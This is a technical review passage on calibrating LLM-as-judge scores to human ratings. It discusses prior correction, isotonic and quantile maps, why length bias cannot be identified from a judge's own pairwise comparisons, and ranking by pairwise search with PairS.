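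## The argument that judges and people apply different standards

Liu and colleagues argue that changing how often a judge gives each score won't bring it into agreement with people, because judges and people give the same score to different kinds of text.

### The argument

They start from Bayes' rule, which splits a judge's probabilities into two parts:

P_judge(score | text) ∝ P_judge(text | score) × P_judge(score)

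The left side is the probability that the judge gives this text a particular score. The middle term, the likelihood, is the judge's evaluation standard, meaning which texts tend to get that score. The last term is the judge's score prior. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The same formula applies to human raters, who have their own standard and prior.

Suppose a judge gives more 4s than people do. It may have a habit of giving 4s, or it may give 4s to summaries that people find disjointed. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues assume that the judge and the people share a standard. The standard then cancels out, which leaves a formula for the human scores:

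P_human(score | text) ∝ P_judge(score | text) × P_human(score) / P_judge(score)

This is prior correction with the human prior as its target. They estimate the judge's prior by averaging its probabilities for each score over all the texts, and the human prior by counting how often the raters gave each score. The argument has four steps:

1. A judge's scores depend on its standard and its prior, and so do people's.
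2. If only the priors differed, replacing the judge's prior with the human one would reproduce the human scores.
3. The replacement leaves a gap.
4. Therefore the standards differ.

They conclude that different standards are the main cause of the disagreement. They suggest, but didn't test, that LLMs acquire their standards from the text they are first trained on.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues tried the replacement on coherence scores from 1 to 5, with one judge for each collection.

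| Collection | Judge | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.62 | 1.16 | −28% |
| SummEval (summaries) | Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.86 | +10% |

Because the judge and the collection change together, the results don't show whether the stories or GPT-3.5 made the correction more successful on HANNA.

The paper calls these figures the mean absolute error but gives no formula. They are probably the average distance between the judge's score and the human score for the same text. They can't be the average difference between the bars of the paper's two score histograms, because each histogram has five shares that add up to 1, which limits that average to 0.4. It is also unclear whether the judge's score is its most likely grade or a probability-weighted average.

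The test gave calibration an advantage. The human prior came from human annotations, apparently of the same texts, so the correction used information that a designer wouldn't have about new texts. The error on SummEval still rose after the correction.

Both judges were also weak. Before the correction, their coherence scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.22 for GPT-3.5 on HANNA and 0.23 for Mistral on SummEval. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.35 and 0.44 on the same collections, but the paper does not report replacing its prior.

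This weakness matters because the formal definition also counts a judge that simply can't grade well as having a different standard. A judge that graded at random would have a different "standard" from people's, since the answers it scored 4 would look just like those it scored 2. So a gap in the experiment doesn't show that the judge consistently values something different.

### The same correction with more judges

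Asato and colleagues used a similar correction as a baseline for five small open judges. They estimated each judge's prior by sampling and fitted a smooth curve to the human scores. The table gives the average squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily than mean absolute error does.

| Task | Error without correction | Error with human prior | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
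| Similarity of two sentences | 3.01 | 2.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 2.86 | 1.10 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.15 | 1.94 | 3 of 5 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 1.75 | 2.43 | 1 of 5 |

Replacing the prior improved every judge's ratings of sentence pairs but did not reliably help with text quality. This fits the argument of Liu and colleagues if judges and people agree more about whether two sentences mean the same thing than about whether an answer is helpful. But the judges also had more room to improve on the sentence tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's similarity ratings were typically off by about three points on a scale of 0 to 5.

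In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that the correction had mixed effects. They tested four open models on English–German translations and English grammar corrections. In the translation task, they estimated the human prior from separate data, as a designer would have to.

Correction made the translation scores less concentrated on a few values for all four models. But across the two tasks, it raised the correlation with human scores in four cases and lowered it in four. The largest gain was from 0.25 to 0.30, and the largest loss was from 0.18 to 0.02. Giving a judge a more human-like spread of scores therefore doesn't reliably improve its agreement with people about individual texts.

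### Whether only the priors could differ

If two raters grade the same texts, it is almost impossible for them to share a standard but have different priors.

Suppose a judge and a panel of people mark the same summaries as good or bad, and share a standard under which 80% of good summaries are well organised, compared with 20% of bad ones. If the people call half the summaries good, then 50% of the collection must be well organised (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the judge calls 80% good, then 68% must be (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Both figures can't be true of the same collection, so a difference in how often the two use each grade implies a difference in standards.

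The assumption makes more sense in its original setting, label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) defines this as a change in how common each class is, while the items within each class stay the same. For example, a disease may become more common in winter without changing its symptoms. In that case the mix of patients changes, whereas a judge and a human panel grade the same texts.

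The judge and the people can still share a standard if we treat the judge's prior as a tendency it acquired in training, such as rating most summaries as good. But averaging the judge's probabilities over the graded texts then no longer measures that tendency correctly.

| | Chance of "good" if well organised | Chance of "good" if not |
|---|---|---|
| People (prior of 50% good) | 80% | 20% |
| Judge (prior of 80% good) | 94% | 50% |
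| Judge after correction | 86% | 28% |

Half the summaries are well organised, so the judge's average is 72%, not 80%. The formula would reproduce the human figures exactly with 80%, but with 72% the correction is too weak, and a gap remains even though the judge and the human raters apply the same standard.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) estimates the prior from samples the model generates instead of averaging over the test texts. Liu and colleagues cite this method but average over real texts, so part of their remaining gap may come from a badly measured prior. A badly measured prior probably doesn't explain why the error rose on SummEval, because the correction in the example, though too weak, still removes more than half of the gap.

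### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Replacing a prior also requires accurate probabilities, and the 2019 label-shift paper notes that modern neural networks often don't provide them. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) takes the idea that confidence should match accuracy and applies it to all possible answers at once. For example, of the texts that a judge gives a 20% chance of being a 3 and an 80% chance of being a 4, a fifth should really be 3s.

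Prior correction barely changes near-certain scores, so overconfidence alone can leave a gap between LLM judges and human raters. Liu and colleagues themselves report that GPT-3.5's probabilities in pairwise comparisons were heavily skewed, which made the model hard to calibrate.

However, their results don't fit this explanation well. The correction reduced the error for GPT-3.5, the overconfident judge, and increased it for Mistral. Many of Mistral's probabilities in pairwise comparisons were between 30% and 70%, far enough from the extremes for a correction to work. Its probabilities for scores from 1 to 5 may have been more extreme, but the paper doesn't report them.

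Making a judge less certain doesn't necessarily help either. Sato and colleagues tried this by raising the models' temperature. The scores spread out more, but their correlation with human scores didn't reliably improve, and in the translation task it peaked at the model's usual setting.

A designer could correct the probabilities first and then replace the prior. The 2019 paper does this with a version of temperature scaling that adds a separate adjustment for each class. This method needs labelled items. Liu and colleagues reweighted the raw probabilities instead.

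### Whether noisy human ratings could explain the gap

Human ratings vary, so even a perfect correction would leave some error. Suppose raters give a story a 2 a quarter of the time, a 3 half of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. A judge that reproduced those probabilities exactly would have a mean score of 3. That score would differ by an average of 0.5 points from a single rater's score and 0.31 points from the mean of three raters' scores.

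Noise in the human ratings can't alone explain the remaining error of 1.16 points on HANNA, assuming the error is measured per story. Even if three raters had given every story a 1 or a 5 at random, a judge that always answered 3 would differ from their mean score by only 1.0 point on average. The remaining error on SummEval, 0.86 points, is below that limit, but the experts agreed far too closely for noise to explain most of it.

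Noise also doesn't explain why a correction would make scores worse. If the standards were the same and the probabilities and priors were accurate, the corrected average would have the smallest possible expected squared error. Yet the human-prior correction used by Asato and colleagues raised Qwen2.5 14B's squared error on summary coherence from 1.22 to 3.50. At least one of those assumptions must be badly wrong for that judge, but the result doesn't show which.

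### Whether one method can stand for all calibration

Liu and colleagues list several existing calibration methods, including rewriting the criteria and swapping the order of texts, and conclude that such methods are insufficient. For direct scoring, they report results for only one method, replacing the judge's prior.

Prototypical calibration sorts a model's predictions into clusters and matches each cluster to an answer. It can draw a curved boundary between answers, but Zhou and colleagues found that it tends to overfit.

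*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a second model to cancel biases that the two models share:

adjusted log-probability = log P_main − λ × log P_assistant

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The second model takes the same text as input, so the correction can differ between texts, whereas replacing a prior uses the same weights for every text.

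In tests by Asato and colleagues, other corrections with fixed weights worked better than replacing the prior with the real human distribution. On the coherence of summaries, contextual calibration lowered the average squared error from 2.15 to 1.40 without any human ratings, compared with 1.94 for the human prior. Their own method lowered it to 1.02. For Qwen, their method lowered the error to 0.84, while the human prior nearly tripled it. A failed replacement may therefore mean that the weights were wrong, and other weights might have worked better.

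The experiment also says little about score maps, which can change even the scores that a judge gives with certainty.

### Whether a 28% reduction is a failure

On HANNA, the correction removed more than a quarter of the error, so GPT-3.5's prior caused a substantial part of the disagreement. The experiment is better evidence that priors aren't the whole problem than that they aren't the main one. Different standards can't account for all of the remaining 72%, because some of it comes from noisy ratings and perhaps from inaccurate probabilities or a badly measured prior.

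An average error of 1.16 points is still large on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't report the error from giving every story the same middling score, which a designer would also need to know to tell whether the corrected scores are useful.

### Whether newer judges still have different standards

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B date from 2023. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested newer judges, including GPT-4.1, with a method that looks for different standards more directly. They assume that each text has an underlying human score and that the judge's underlying score depends on it in this way:

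judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

The features include length, tone and formatting. The model also has separate cut-offs between grades for the judge and the people. If a judge is only more generous, its cut-offs differ from the people's but every γ is zero. A nonzero γ means the judge and the people treat that feature differently, which is a difference in standards.

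On 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, all six judges valued bold text more than people did, and length and creativity less. GPT-4.1 differed least from people. Its γ for length was −0.54, compared with −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because they depend on how extreme each judge's probabilities are. The differences weren't statistically significant on technical questions, but that test used a smaller sample.

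These results are correlations, so something related to length could be the real cause. They also don't show that standards are the main problem. Maia Polo and colleagues found that adjusting the judge's scale and cut-offs alone produced the largest improvements in predicting human ratings, while adding the features helped less.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) gives examples of an LLM judge and human raters applying different standards. When rating how faithfully a model had interpreted people's statements, the judge marked down interpretations that went beyond the literal wording, even when human raters thought the inference was right. It also gave top scores to responses that repeated the topic without interpreting it, but human raters considered these responses weak.

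The gap between judges and people seems to depend heavily on whether the question has a verifiable answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

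A strong judge can come very close to people on a factual task. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 differed from the mean of two annotators by an average of 0.23 points. The annotators differed from each other by 0.38, so each was 0.19 from their mean, only slightly closer than Claude.

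The task was fairly easy, since the annotators gave matching pairs an average of 9.8 and other pairs about 1.9. With some prompts, the judges' scores for the matching pairs alone correlated with the human scores at only 0.23 to 0.41. This may be partly because the human scores for those pairs varied so little.

### Removing a preference for certain numbers

When an LLM judge gives a particular score often, the cause may be a bias toward that number regardless of the text, or the way the judge assesses the texts. The average used to estimate the judge's prior does not separate these causes. Asato and colleagues try to isolate the first with their random-number method.

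The ten wordings of the request are the most predictable of 100 that a model wrote. The judge's average probability for each number sets the weight for that score:

weight for score s = (uniform share / share of s among the random numbers)^λ

On a five-point scale, the uniform share is 20%. If a judge picks 4 for 40% of its random numbers and λ is 1, the correction halves the weight of every 4. A smaller λ makes the correction weaker.

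Different models leaned towards different scores. Llama and Prometheus tended to give the highest numbers, Gemma tended to give numbers at both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended to give 1. These tendencies may partly come from the training that teaches models to follow instructions and match people's preferences. Sato and colleagues compared models before and after that training and found that the scores they gave translations became much more concentrated, often around 8 on a scale of 0 to 9. This happened even though the human scores were distributed differently for each language pair.

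The correction worked best when the random-number request came after the instructions for the grading task. This version improved the coherence scores and raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity and from 0.56 to 0.62 for relatedness. About four-fifths of the gain on similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four judges rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

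The correction barely helped when the judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4, raising the average rank correlation from 0.13 to 0.14. People gave 4 most often, while every judge except Prometheus gave most answers a 3. But the judges didn't favour 3 when they picked random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability. Another contributor may have been the scoring instructions, which define a 4 as an answer that "perfectly and comprehensively addresses" the request and a 3 as a successful answer that "could be slightly more comprehensive". A judge that applied this wording strictly would give a 3 to many good answers that people gave a 4. That would be a difference in standards, and measuring the judge's preference for numbers wouldn't detect it.

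## What corrections fitted to human labels repair and what they leave

If people have scored a sample of the texts, a designer can use those scores to correct a judge that grades too generously or too harshly. A correction that uses only the judge's score will rarely improve the judge's ranking of the texts. One that also uses other information, such as the length of each text, can change the ranking, but not always for the better.

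### Why a score map can't correct a ranking

Let f be an order-preserving map, and let J(a) and J(b) be the judge's scores for texts a and b. The proof takes two lines:

if J(a) < J(b), then f(J(a)) ≤ f(J(b))

if J(a) = J(b), then f(J(a)) = f(J(b))

The first line defines an order-preserving map, so a pair that the judge put in the wrong order stays in the wrong order or becomes a tie. The second line holds for any function of the judge's score, so tied texts stay tied.

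Suppose people and a judge score four texts, and a designer fits an isotonic regression to the results.

| Text | Human score | Judge's score | Score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| MAE | | 1.25 | 0.50 |

People gave a lower score to the text that the judge graded 4 than to the one it graded 3, so isotonic regression maps both grades to 1.5. It maps the judge's 5s to 4.5, the average of the human scores 4 and 5.

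The error falls by 60%, but the map doesn't correct the order of any pair. The judge had wrongly ranked text 1 above text 2, and now they tie. Texts 3 and 4 tied before and still do, so someone who wants the best text has to guess between them.

New ties can still change the rank correlation. Kendall's τ rises from 0.50 to 0.67 here because a tie lowers τ less than a reversed pair does. The change is usually much smaller in a large collection, and τ can rise or fall, since merging two grades also ties texts that the judge had ordered correctly.

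### How much of the error a map removes

Subasic and colleagues tested 17 corrections on scores from GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller judges, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The judges graded texts in five collections on a scale of 1 to 5. One collection was SummEval, and the others contained chatbot answers or replies from longer conversations. For each combination of judge, collection and criterion, the researchers fitted the corrections to 70% of the texts and measured the error on the other 30%.

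The table shows medians across these combinations for some of the corrections. The first row is calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper. The third column measures how far the scores would have to move, on average, to have the same distribution as the human scores.

| Correction | MAE | Distance from the human distribution | Exact matches with the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
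| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching cut the median error by 31% and made the distribution of scores more like the human one. Isotonic regression cut the error by 26% but made the distribution less like the human one, because it replaces each grade with an average of human scores, which pulls the scores towards the middle of the scale.

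The difference between the methods is less certain than the overall improvement. The paper's plots show the version of each method that performed best on the test texts, which probably overstates the performance of methods with many versions. Quantile matching had many because it updated its map after every labelled text, whereas isotonic regression had only one.

The ranking of the texts didn't improve. The median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction, and the median Kendall's τ stayed at 0.450. Some individual correlations could still have risen slightly while others fell.

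Some corrections fitted to human labels don't have to preserve the order of the judge's scores. Most of these use only the judge's score, so they can reorder only whole grades, for example by placing every 3 above every 4. The data would rarely support this, because people usually give higher scores to answers the judge scored 4 than to those it scored 3.

A map for five grades has few numbers to estimate, so it doesn't need many labels. Methods fitted to only 200 labelled texts typically had about the same error as those fitted to all the available labels. Using only 100 made the error about 2% larger.

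Correction also brought the smaller judges' errors closer to those of the larger ones. Averaged over the methods, it closed 84% of the MAE gap between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 points. A designer could therefore use the cheaper GPT-OSS-20b to estimate scores, though not necessarily to pick the best text.

### Why one collection resisted every method

BiGGen Bench has a separate rubric for each question, while the other four collections use the same rubric for every text or one for each criterion or skill. On those four, most methods reached an error close to 0.65 points, the average for methods fitted once to all the labels. No method reached that level on BiGGen Bench.

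A single score map corrects a given grade the same way wherever it appears. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 4 under different rubrics, and people give one a 5 and the other a 3. The best single map leaves both at 4, so each is still off by a point. A separate map for each rubric could correct both, but fitting each map would require enough human scores under that rubric. The human-scored English part of BiGGen Bench has only four answers for each of its 695 questions.

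Subasic and colleagues conclude that the uniformity of the task matters more than the choice of judge, the method or the amount of data. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests mainly on one collection, which also differs from the others by covering nine separate abilities, including planning and tool use. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the rubrics.

Calibration can still help on BiGGen Bench. Maia Polo and colleagues tested their statistical model, Bridge, on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, fitting it to between 20 and 320 human ratings and averaging the results over six judges. Even without features such as length, Bridge matched human ratings more often than the uncorrected judges did, and its probabilities were more accurate. The BiGGen Bench test questions were not used to fit Bridge.

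The two studies' findings are compatible. Subasic and colleagues asked whether the error fell to a level typical of all five collections, while Maia Polo and colleagues asked whether the corrected judge did better than the uncorrected one. A judge's error on BiGGen Bench can fall after correction and still be larger than its error on the other collections.

Bridge can also break some ties because it uses the judge's probabilities instead of its final grade. But without extra features, it keeps the order of the judge's underlying scores, as long as those scores rise with human scores.

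Giving the judges human-rated examples in the prompt worked less well than fitting Bridge to human ratings.

### What the 142% improvement measures

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* reports the largest improvement in this literature, an average gain of 142% across 29 tasks in accuracy, or how often the judge's label exactly matches the human one. This figure is an average of relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as a gain of 25% and a rise from 5% to 80% counts as 1,500%.

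Two tasks with very low starting accuracy produce most of the average:

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of SummEval summaries | 4.5% → 79.7% | 3.3% → 79.7% | 2.6% → 80.2% |
| Type of response to a medical question | 5.6% → 79.9% | 11.0% → 68.1% | 5.6% → 75.1% |

These two tasks account for about four-fifths of the 142%. The average gain on the other 27 is a little under 30%, which is still useful. Claude's accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on four of the 29 tasks.

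The paper calls its method a linear mapping and describes it with matrices, but it amounts to a lookup table. The weight that links a judge's label j to a human label h is:

weight = (number of texts labelled j by the judge and h by people) / (number of texts labelled j by the judge + λ)

Here λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method replaces each of the judge's labels with the human label that has the largest weight, which is the one people used most often for the texts the judge gave that label. It usually learns the table from 100 labelled texts.

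On the medical task, the judges often chose "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". The table changes "non-serious" to "not medical", which corrects a consistent difference in how the judges and the nurse used the labels. One or two labelled examples of each category produced most of the improvement.

All three judges ended up with almost the same accuracy on fluency, which suggests that the table turned nearly every grade into the most common human one. If so, a designer could have reached about 80% accuracy without a judge by giving every summary that grade.

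The lookup table doesn't have to preserve order, so it could in principle place a judge's 3s above its 4s, but it can't break ties.

### Why the rank correlation sometimes moves

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tested calibration in a system called Jury-on-Demand. For each text, the system predicts which of ten LLM judges are most likely to agree with people, then averages those judges' scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. They fitted a separate isotonic map for each judge on each collection, retrained the system on the new scores, and compared Kendall's τ before and after.

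On the groundedness of answers (whether the source material supports them), τ rose from 0.67 to 0.69, but on the completeness of summaries it fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Neither change isolates the effect of the maps, because retraining can change which judges the system selects. Averaging several judges' mapped scores can also produce a different order from averaging their original scores.

The increase for groundedness disappears when the three collections are examined separately:

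| Collection | τ before calibration | τ after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CAQA | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RAGTruth | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| All three together | 0.67 | 0.69 |

No individual collection improved, so the overall gain probably comes from comparing texts in different collections. Each collection has its own map, so two texts with the same original score can get different scores if they come from different collections. That helps someone ranking texts across collections, but not someone choosing between answers within one.

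Individual judges show the same pattern. For summary completeness, Gemini 2.5 Flash's τ fell on each of the three collections, but its overall τ rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

Its τ fell most on UniSumEval, from 0.62 to 0.54. Li and colleagues report that the map turned many 5s into 4s. τ probably fell because the judge could no longer tell these texts from those that already had a 4. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge underestimating the human scores, but underestimation alone can't explain it, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves τ unchanged.

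For some weak judges, the map gave every text the same score, as the straight line did for Judge Y. This happened to Llama 3.2 3B on all three groundedness collections, so its rank correlation was undefined.

### Corrections that can reorder texts

To correct a ranking, a designer has to add information that the judge's score doesn't contain, for example by predicting the human score from both the judge's score and the length of the text.

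*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared this approach with isotonic regression. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows how often its scores agreed with a set of reference scores about which of two answers was better. The paper doesn't say whether the reference scores came from people.

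| Correction | Agreement on the better answer |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 66.5% |
| Model with further features | 58.8% |

These percentages exclude tied pairs. Isotonic regression can therefore produce the 0.2-point change without correcting any pair, because it can create ties that remove some wrong pairs from the count.

Adding features appears to have made the judge worse. Landesberg attributes this to overfitting, meaning the model learned patterns in the texts used to fit it that didn't hold for other texts.

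The way ties are counted may also explain much of the drop. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the pairs tied and didn't count towards the 66.3%. Adding features breaks many of those ties, which brings those pairs into the count. If the correction left accuracy at 66.3% on the original third of the pairs and got 55% of the others right, the total would be 58.8%, which is the reported figure. That would be a small improvement, because guessing at random on the tied pairs would get about 50% right.

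A second test fits this explanation. Landesberg applied the corrections to five judges on 500 questions and also measured recovery. Recovery is 0% if a judge chooses among four answers no better than at random, and 100% if it always picks the best one.

| Correction | Change in Pearson's r | Change in agreement on the better answer | Change in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | +23% | +0.8 points | −0.3 points |
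| Model with length added | +38% | −3.7 points | +2.6 points |

With length added, agreement fell but the judges chose slightly better answers, by 2.6 points. Length probably carried some information about the reference scores, although the gain is small enough to be noise. Landesberg argues that length broke the ties in a way unrelated to quality, but the uncorrected judges already broke ties at random, so this should not have improved their choices.

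The first row shows that a common way to report calibration can mislead. Isotonic regression raised the Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores by almost a quarter without improving the judges' choices. This is possible because the correlation can rise when only the spacing of the scores changes.

### Why comparisons alone can't reveal a length bias

Designers often include answer length in a correction because they believe that LLM judges overrate long answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge's own comparisons, without human labels, don't contain the information needed to estimate and remove this preference.

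They use a standard model of pairwise comparison with two extra terms:

log-odds that the judge prefers a to b = (θ_a − θ_b) + c × (x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is its length or another visible feature, c is the strength of the judge's preference for that feature, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Now choose any number δ, add δ × x to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c. The first two terms become:

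(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = (θ_a − θ_b) + c(x_a − x_b)

The δs cancel, so the model predicts exactly the same verdicts. Suppose the judge prefers a long answer (x = 1) to a short one (x = 0) 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Quality of the long answer minus the short one | c | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
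| The long answer is better, and the judge ignores length | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answers are equally good, and the judge likes length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The long answer is worse, and the judge likes length a lot | −1 | 2 | 1 |

More comparisons don't help to determine c. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the largest with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In every set, all the values of c they tried fitted the data equally well. The preference for the first answer, κ, doesn't have this problem, because the judge can see each pair in both orders while the quality of the answers stays the same.

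Statisticians have known about this kind of problem for decades, but it is easy to miss with LLM judges because the software still returns a value for c. The usual method assumes that differences in quality and bias are probably modest, which makes one explanation look more likely than the rest. In effect, it assumes that length and quality are unrelated and treats any tendency of the judge to favour longer answers as bias.

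That assumption is sometimes right. Xu and colleagues built test answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them, so that longer answers were no better. They measured the share of the five best answers out of 30 that each judge would find. The correction raised this share from 50% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56% to 76% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred short answers, the correction lowered the share from 93% to 87%.

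In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality increased. In the main simulation, it began to do harm when the correlation reached about 0.45. With other settings, this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

### When removing a length preference helps

The results on existing collections depend on whether the human raters valued length. LLMBar consists of pairs of answers with human verdicts. In its "Neighbor" set, the worse answer is designed to look attractive, while its "Natural" set contains ordinary pairs.

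| Texts | How length relates to the human verdicts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | People preferred the longer answer in 13% of pairs | Agreement with people | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Natural | People preferred the longer answer in 56% of pairs | Agreement with people | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | People gave longer summaries higher scores | Share of the best summaries found | 52% | 43% |

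On the Neighbor pairs, GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, three times as often as people did. Removing its preference for length and formatting brought it much closer to the human verdicts. On SummEval, raters tended to judge longer summaries better, perhaps because these left out less of the article, so removing the preference there discarded useful information.

Xu and colleagues fitted the LLMBar correction to human verdicts, so it could reflect how much weight people gave to length. The SummEval correction used no human scores and assumed that length was irrelevant. The drop from 52% to 43% is evidence against that assumption, but not against using length as a feature, because a correction fitted to SummEval's human scores might have kept the length preference.

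The gain on the Neighbor pairs also calls for caution, because the corrected judge may have learned little more than to prefer short answers, which would not help on ordinary text. People preferred the longer answer in only 13% of these pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would agree with people about 87% of the time, close to the corrected judge's 86%.

Xu and colleagues suggest checking the correction against a small number of trusted verdicts and applying it only if the corrected judge agrees with them at least as often as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule on sets of answers where the correction would do harm and sets where it would help. With 10 or more trusted verdicts, the rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 it allowed a helpful one only 59% of the time.

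Another solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, their quality cancels out of the formula, and we can read c directly from the judge's verdict. Xu and colleagues tested four judges and confirmed that this makes the length preference measurable.

Measuring a judge's preference for longer answers doesn't show whether people share it. Readers may also prefer the longer version, for example because it is easier to follow, and removing the judge's preference would then move its ratings further from theirs. A designer who wants the judge to agree with people needs human verdicts on the same pairs, so that the correction removes only the difference between the two preferences.

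That difference can change direction from one collection to another. GPT-4o mini overvalued length on the Neighbor pairs but, like the other judges that Maia Polo and colleagues tested, undervalued it on Chatbot Arena. They also found that judges undervalued length on BiGGen Bench. The length correction in the AlpacaEval benchmark assumes the opposite, that judges overvalue length. A correction fitted to the Neighbor pairs would make GPT-4o mini penalise long answers, but it would need to reward them more to match the Chatbot Arena users.

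## Asking for comparisons or rewriting the prompt instead

An order-preserving map can't correct a wrong ranking, but a designer can get a new one by asking the judge which of two texts is better instead of asking for a score, or by rewriting the instructions.

### Ranking texts by comparing them

Replacing the judge's score prior still left a gap with human raters, so Liu and colleagues turned to pairwise comparisons. They argue that LLM judges and people apply more similar standards when comparing two texts than when scoring one, and note that developers train chatbots on human choices between pairs of answers. Their 2024 method, Pairwise-preference Search (PairS), builds a full ranking from a limited number of comparisons.

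The prompt asks the judge to answer A or B. PairS takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters and rescales them to add up to 1, so each comparison shows how strongly the judge prefers one text. Ideally, the final ranking would fit the judge's preferences on every pair:

fit of a ranking = product, over all pairs, of P(judge prefers the higher-ranked text)

Finding the best ranking by this measure takes 120 comparisons for 16 summaries, and no known method finds it efficiently for large collections.

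PairS saves comparisons by assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive, so a judge that prefers text 1 to text 2 and text 2 to text 3 should also prefer text 1 to text 3. Ranking then becomes an ordinary sorting problem, which PairS solves with merge sort. Merge sort combines single texts into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on. Each merge only compares the best remaining texts from the two lists, so 16 summaries need at most 49 comparisons.

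Suppose the judge has already sorted four summaries into two lists, W above X and Y above Z, with a probability of 90% each time. These are its preferences between the lists:

| Pair | Preferred summary | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| W and Y | Y | 55% |
| W and Z | W | 80% |
| X and Z | X | 80% |
| X and Y | X | 80% |

The simplest version, PairS-greedy, always takes the preferred summary. It compares W with Y and puts Y first, then compares W with Z and takes W, then compares X with Z and takes X. The result is Y, W, X, Z. The merge never compares X with Y, so it ranks Y higher even though the judge prefers X. The judge's preferences form a cycle (W over X, X over Y, Y over W), so the assumption of transitivity fails.

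A second version, PairS-beam, keeps several partial rankings at once. The choice between W and Y was almost even, so it also tries putting W first. It then compares X with Y, takes X, and adds Y and Z in their existing order. To choose between the two rankings, it multiplies the probabilities for neighbouring texts:

Y, W, X, Z: 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.40

W, X, Y, Z: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65

The second ranking is better, though it requires one extra comparison. It contradicts the judge only on the nearly even choice between W and Y.

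Following every alternative would take too many comparisons, so PairS-beam drops the less preferred option when the judge is confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, where p is the probability of one answer:

uncertainty = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This is highest at 50%. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% with natural logarithms.

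Pruning works badly if the judge is overconfident, because the search then rarely considers a second option. Landesberg tested this kind of probability on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. When a judge gave the first answer more than an 80% chance of being better (98% on average), that answer was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability reduced the average calibration error from 27 percentage points to 12.

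Large collections need a further shortcut. The 1,056 HANNA stories form 557,040 pairs, so Liu and colleagues rank 100 stories first and then use binary search to place each of the others in that ranking. With Mistral 7B, this took 7,571 comparisons and reached a rank correlation of 0.29 with human coherence scores. Beam search over the whole collection took 24,733 comparisons and reached 0.32.

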